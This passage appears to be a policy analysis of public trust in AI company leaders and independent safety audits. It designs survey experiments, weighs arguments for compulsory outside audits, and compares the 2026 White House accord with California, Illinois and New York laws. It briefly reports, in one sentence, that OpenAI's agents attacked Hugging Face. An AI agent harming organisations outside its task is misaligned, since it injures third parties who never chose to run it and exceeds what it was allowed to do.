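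A more promising approach is to vary what people are told about companies' voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how far they had carried out commitments from 2023. On sharing information, two companies scored 100% and six scored 25%. A researcher could tell one randomly assigned group about the two companies, another about the six, and a third nothing about commitments. Both texts would be true, and neither would need to mention danger. Because each text would leave out some of the results, all participants should see the full results at the end.

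A second text would change perceived risk without mentioning AI company leaders. It could be an accurate account of how criminals use AI to commit fraud. Half of the people in each of the three groups would read it, making six groups. In terms of Aghion's model, the text about promises changes people's beliefs about $\alpha$, and the text about fraud changes their beliefs about $e$.

After reading the texts, participants should first answer Quinnipiac's question on independent safety standards, using a seven-point scale instead of choosing between support and opposition. They would then be asked whether the people who run an AI company would tell the public about a serious safety problem, followed by questions about how dangerous AI is. If the trust question came first, some people would adjust their answer on standards to match their answer on trust.

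The survey should also ask about rules for an unrelated industry, such as food. If the text about broken promises raises support for stricter food rules too, it has probably made people angrier at big companies in general. Asking everyone the main questions again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts.

Before drawing any conclusion about standards, the researcher has to compare the groups' answers to the trust question to see whether the texts changed trust. If people who read about broken promises trust the leaders as much as everyone else does, unchanged support for standards only means that the text failed to lower trust. This could well happen, because most Americans already distrust the leaders and may find broken promises unsurprising. The text about kept promises may provide the better test, because trust has more room to rise than to fall. If distrust does drive support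 for standards, that text should lower support.

**How many people.** Suppose a share $p_1$ of one group supports standards and a share $p_2$ of another does. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Detecting a rise in support from 86% to 91% takes about 635 people per group, and detecting a fall to 81% takes about 860. The fall needs more people because answers vary more as support gets closer to 50%. If weighting gives the sample a design effect of 1.5, each group needs about 950 people to detect the rise and 1,290 to detect the fall.

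Five points is an optimistic estimate, however. Suppose that trust and support are as closely linked as in the 2023 survey on slowing AI by Bullock and colleagues, and that the link exists entirely because distrust raises support. Even a text that cut the share of distrustful people from 74% to 64%, a large effect for a few sentences, would then lower support only from 86% to about 83.2%. Detecting that drop would take around 2,600 people per group.

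This is the main reason for the seven-point scale. It also registers people who move from strong to mild support, so about 1,150 people per group would be enough under the same assumptions. The researcher can also recruit fewer people by combining groups, since half of those who read each text about promises will have read the text about fraud and half will not.

**Separating trust from perceived risk.** Each text will probably affect both trust and perceived risk. Some people who read about broken promises will decide that AI is more dangerous, and some who read about fraud will blame the companies. Holding perceived risk constant in a regression would not solve this, because the texts themselves have changed perceived risk. People who report the same risk after reading different texts may have started out with different views, so the groups being compared would no longer be similar.

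A better method uses the fact that the texts change the two beliefs by different amounts. If $\Delta D$ is a text's effect on distrust, $\Delta R$ its effect on perceived risk and $\Delta S$ its effect on support, then

$$\Delta S = \beta_D\,\Delta D + \beta_R\,\Delta R,$$

where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_R$ are the effects of distrust and perceived risk on support. Each text gives one such equation, and two equations are enough to find both unknowns.

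Here is an invented example, with all effects in standard deviations.

| | Distrust | Perceived risk | Support for standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about broken promises | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| Text about fraud | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.25 |

Solving the equations gives 0.1 for $\beta_D$ and 0.6 for $\beta_R$. The text about broken promises increased distrust a lot and support somewhat, but more than half of the extra support in the first row came from the small increase in perceived risk. A researcher who looked only at that row would attribute the extra support to distrust.

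The method assumes that the texts affect support only by changing distrust and perceived risk. A text about broken promises could violate this assumption by convincing people that voluntary promises don't work, even when the people making them are sincere. That belief would raise support for binding standards without any change in distrust, so the survey should measure it too. Estimates of two separate effects are also less precise than an estimate of one, so the sample would have to be larger than the one calculated from the formula.

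Testing the other direction, whether checks raise trust, needs a separate experiment. Everyone would read about the same new AI model. One group would learn nothing about testing, and another would learn that the company had tested the model and found it safe. Two more groups would learn that an outside organisation had tested it, with one group told that it passed and the other that it had a serious fault. The model would have to be fictional, since all four descriptions can't be true of a real one.

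Comparing a pass on the company's own test with a pass on the outsider's would show how much independence adds to people's trust in the leaders. The version with the fault is just as important, because a fall in trust when the model fails would show that people are paying attention to the result. If trust instead rises whenever an outsider has done the testing, even after a failure, companies could gain trust just by hiring auditors, however badly their models did.

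## What low trust does and does not justify in laws and audits

People who cite distrust of AI company leaders as a reason for independent safety standards are usually making an argument like this:

1. The public distrusts AI company leaders.
2. Leaders whom the public distrusts should not judge the safety of their own products.
3. An independent body would judge it better.
4. So the law should make companies meet independent standards.

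The argument could be sound even if distrust has nothing to do with why people support standards. But polls can establish only the first premise, because the second is about fairness and incentives and the third is about how well evaluators do their job.

### Whether distrust disqualifies anyone

The first premise is roughly true, though some of the 74% in Quinnipiac's poll may have had no view of the leaders. But it describes public opinion, and the leaders may deserve more trust than they get. An honest but unknown chief executive would do badly in a forced choice, as Amodei probably did. If a charming chief executive won the trust of 80% of the public without making his models any safer, the case for checking them would lose its first premise.

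The second premise is also too broad. If public distrust were enough to disqualify someone from judging safety, Congress couldn't write the standards either, because most Americans distrust it too.

Conflict of interest is a better argument for independent safety standards than distrust. A company that finds a serious fault just before a release will usually lose money by reporting it, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if it keeps quiet. AI agents can harm organizations that didn't choose to run them, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The conflict exists even when the chief executive is popular. Accountants likewise audit companies that everyone admires.

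Lawmakers have a weaker conflict of interest, because AI companies and their investors fund political campaigns. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in support when it launched (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, around 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms (Common Dreams, 2026, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*). One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for AI regulation, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The concern is still reasonable, and it is a reason to give whoever writes the standards some independence from politicians as well as from companies.

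Public distrust still matters in the repaired argument, though less. It gives lawmakers a reason to look into what the companies are doing. It also means that a company's assurances won't reassure many people, even when true, so an honest developer would benefit from a credible outside check.

### Whether an outsider would judge better

The people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it. An outside evaluator may have less skill, time and access, and could miss faults that the company's own staff would find. Let $c$ be the chance that a check finds a serious fault and $h$ the chance that whoever finds it reports it. The chance that the check exposes the fault is $ch$.

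Independence improves $h$, the share of found faults that are reported, but not $c$, the share of faults found. In an invented example, a company's own team finds 90% of serious faults but reports only half of them, so it exposes 45%. An outsider who finds 60% and reports 95% of those exposes 57%. If the outsider finds only 40%, it exposes 38%, which is less than the company's own team does.

Fortunately, the argument doesn't need the outsider to beat the company, because both can test the same model. If the two checks miss faults independently of each other, the company and the weaker outsider together expose

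$$1-(1-0.45)(1-0.38) = 66\%.$$

Together, the two checks would expose a smaller share of faults than this in practice, because a fault that is hard for one to find is probably hard for the other. The company might also test less carefully once it knows someone else is checking. In this example, though, the share of faults the company exposes would have to fall from 45% to about 11% before the outside check did more harm than good.

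In May 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill requiring audits of large AI developers. John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to the newspaper group CNHI. Amendments then clarified who could conduct the audits, but TechNet, a technology industry association, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

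TechNet's objection has merit because there is no settled way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, but it applies just as much to the company's own judgement. If safety is hard to measure, an optimistic company has more room to resolve doubts in its own favour.

A poll can't show how good evaluators are. In Verasight's poll, 89% of adults said they support independent review, but they were not estimating $c$ or $h$, and the review would catch just as many faults if only 20% supported it. Researchers could better test evaluators by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the evaluators find and report. They should also count the sound models that evaluators wrongly reject, since delaying a useful medical system also does harm.

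### Whether the law should compel it

Suppose outside checks work. Companies could still adopt them voluntarily, which is what the White House chose. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies reached on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The wording of the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four things:

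- internal controls to monitor what its models can do and to keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

Trump defends this approach partly by arguing that the companies will do it anyway. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. He also fears losing ground to China. Claims Journal reports that he opposes slowing data centre construction for that reason, and that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that staying ahead is important. It adds that it's unclear how they would rank this against safety. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, people who had to choose put safe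 development above staying ahead of the rest of the world by about three to one.

Voluntary measures have better arguments in their favour than a promise of good behaviour. They can begin immediately, while a law takes years. Companies can revise them as models change, and the accord does not rule out making them law later. State laws can also conflict with one another. CNHI quotes a critic of the Illinois bill who wanted Illinois, California and New York to follow one framework in the first year of such laws, and complained that the audit requirement departed from it.

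However, voluntary measures are weakest where they are most needed, because a developer with a fault to hide can postpone its audit or leave the agreement. A careful developer may also drop an expensive safeguard when a rival does without it. AI companies varied widely in how well they kept their 2023 commitments to the White House. Waiting to pass a law can also make it harder to pass, since voluntary programmes in other industries have weakened support for stricter regulation.

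The need for flexibility is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave the audit itself optional. A legislature could require the largest developers to submit to outside examination and let an expert agency update the tests every year. The examinations would delay development less if evaluators worked alongside a company during training than if they started after the model was finished.

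Courts can also hold companies to account without setting standards beforehand. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer, which would give it a financial reason to be careful. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for a risk to human existence. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even in a lesser catastrophe, a company couldn't pay damages that exceeded its assets.

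### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

The accord begins by making each company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, who signed it for Meta, said it should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal. In June, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had also named public trust as a purpose of safety frameworks, in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted.

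In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and again in a 2013 TED talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that increasing trust is the wrong aim, because some people don't deserve it. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him with their savings, and he defrauded them. She thinks we should want more trustworthiness, by which she means competence, honesty and reliability, and evidence that lets people tell who is trustworthy, so that they can trust only those who deserve it.

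On this view, we can't say whether 24% trust in AI company leaders is too low or too high until we know how trustworthy they are. If the leaders are unreliable, a campaign that raised the figure to 60% without changing the companies would make matters worse, because more people would mistakenly depend on them.

In her lectures, O'Neill also attacked how Britain held its public services to account. Governments had chosen many of their targets for teachers, doctors and police officers because they were easy to measure. If inspectors judge a school by its exam grades, the school gains by steering pupils towards easier subjects. The teaching gets worse, and parents who notice become more suspicious of the grades. This kind of accountability can therefore damage both trustworthiness and trust.

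An audit that checks only whether AI developers keep their promises could pass a less careful developer and fail a more careful one. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for ten dangers and tests for nine, while another promises to test for three and tests for all three. Only the second would pass, and the first would then have a reason to promise less the next year.

O'Neill's alternative is what she calls intelligent accountability. People explain what they have done to independent judges, who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and who report on it in a way that others can use. Informed judgement is a large part of an auditor's job, so an audit will involve some of the subjective determinations that TechNet complains about. A checklist would make audits less subjective, but companies could satisfy it much more easily without making a model safer.

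Critics can reply that O'Neill is too hard on targets, which sometimes work. For example, waits for hospital treatment in England fell a good deal in the 2000s under strict national targets. She was also defending professions with long-standing duties to patients and pupils, and a company racing to release a product has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. A few fixed requirements, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents, seem sensible alongside expert judgement.

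Her argument also implies that people need to know how much a pass means. Suppose that one in ten new models has a serious fault, and that evaluators never fail a sound model. If evaluators catch 80% of the faulty models, about 2% of those that pass are still faulty. If they catch only 20%, it's about 8%, hardly better than the 10% with no audit. The company can advertise "independently audited" in both cases. If evaluators published their success rates on planted faults, people could tell a strong audit from a weak one.

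O'Neill suggests that one good way to show you are trustworthy is to make yourself vulnerable to the people you want to trust you. A shop does this when it offers refunds with no questions asked. A frontier developer could do it by letting an evaluator publish bad news without the company's permission, or by committing to delay a release if the model fails a test.

### Five questions about the arrangements that exist

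By November 2026 there were several arrangements to compare, and they differ most in whether anyone has to submit to an audit.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI on 9 September 2026. One of them, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), creates a category of state-approved evaluators called independent verification organisations (Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require any company to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

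By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for approving organisations that assess AI companies. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Its annual report to the state must cover its methods and changes in its funding, but need not include what it found at any particular company.

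The companion bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

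From 2028, each of them must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though few of these exist yet for frontier AI. The law also has rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

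The developer writes much of what the auditor checks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires each developer to write and publish a safety framework covering listed subjects, such as catastrophic risk and cybersecurity. According to MS Law Group, which described the bill before the governor signed it, the auditor checks whether the developer is following its framework and whether there are material gaps. This is close to the audit that passes the developer with three easy promises. A strict reading of "material gaps" could prevent that by letting auditors object to what a framework leaves out.

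New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require an independent audit.

| | White House accord | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No |
| Who writes the standard? | The companies | Evaluators propose methods, and the state sets criteria for approving evaluators | Mostly the developer, on subjects set by law | Mostly the developer, on subjects set by law |
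| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The company picks | The company picks and may pay | The developer hires | No auditor |
| What becomes public? | Reports go to a board committee | The state's criteria for approving evaluators | The framework and a summary of the audit | The framework |
| What happens on failure? | The company should fix the problem | No penalty, but a court may consider an audit | Fines | Fines |

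The Illinois fines may be too small to matter, and prominent news coverage of a bad audit summary could cost a company more. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* puts the fines at $3 million, though it is not a legal source and gives a later start date for incident reporting than the law firms' dates suggest. If the figure is right, the fine would be 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to be audited, and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

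The accord has no outside enforcement. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This summary is a little unfair to the accord's provision for outside auditors, although each company can choose its own.

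In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further than the accord by embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. Evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model being trained and question the engineers, which should help them find faults. But they may also come to see the engineers as colleagues and be slower to report faults. The promises are voluntary, and their value depends on who can dismiss the evaluators, whether the evaluators can publish without permission, and whether a bad finding can stop a release.

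None of these arrangements gives the public quite what it has told pollsters it wants.

- **Independent standards.** Quinnipiac's 86% supported requiring companies to meet them. Illinois and New York have requirements, but developers write much of the standard. California's evaluators may develop independent standards that nobody has to meet.
- **Review before release.** Verasight's 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. An annual audit in Illinois could come months after a model's release.
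- **Power to block a release.** 81% would give this to the federal government, and none of the arrangements does.
- **Voluntary or compulsory.** In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% preferred required government review to voluntary review, which counts against the accord, although the accord's auditors are private.

No survey appears to have asked about the details that separate a strict audit from a lenient one, such as whether a company may pay its own auditor at market rates, whether a published summary is enough, whether evaluators should work inside the company, or how large a fine should be. People may have no settled view on these details. A legislator can claim public support for outside review in general, but has to defend a specific design on its merits.

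### How much voters care

A large majority can favour a rule without caring much whether it passes. The best-known evidence that people do care about AI rules is Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which reported on 29 September that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac polling analyst Tim Malloy paraphrased the question as a choice between someone who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit" and someone who is "more go, go, go".

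That question isolates AI from everything else about the candidates. A voter can prefer the candidate who is more cautious about AI and still vote for the other because of taxes or immigration. WSHU reported that voters were "more likely to vote for" a candidate who supports guardrails, which suggests more influence on actual votes than a preference between two hypothetical candidates can show.

The same Quinnipiac release suggests that many voters haven't connected AI to party politics. Asked which party would do a better job on AI, 42% chose the Democrats, 29% chose the Republicans, and 16% gave no opinion. On each of the poll's six other issues, 4% to 6% gave no opinion. A New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier had given Republicans a small lead on AI, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). The polls may have differed in other ways, but such a reversal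 is more likely when many voters hold weak opinions.

In a poll taken after the November midterms by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, as Mills reports. In the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor. This can fit with Cygnal's result because a voter can name many major factors. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and when voters had to pick their most important issue, the economy came first (CBS News, 2026).

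Mills reports that voters approved 27 local ballot measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. But people can oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents cited environmental harm when explaining their opposition, 15% cited quality of life and 10% cited utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

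Public opinion on AI rules therefore looks widely shared but not very strongly held. Lawmakers have little reason to fear voters if they pass a strict audit law, and in Cygnal's poll people named AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. But lawmakers probably also have little to fear if they quietly weaken such a law, because few voters would notice if a legislature let companies choose their own auditors. People who live near a data centre notice it every day, and politicians did respond on that issue. Mills notes that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

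If even 1% of voters switched sides over AI, the margin between two candidates would change by two points, which can matter in a close race. A pollster could measure how often this happens by running a conjoint experiment on candidates instead of policies, randomly varying each candidate's party and positions on AI audits, taxes, abortion and immigration. If support for audits won a candidate an extra 5 points in that experiment, legislators would have much better evidence of strong opinion than the 71%.
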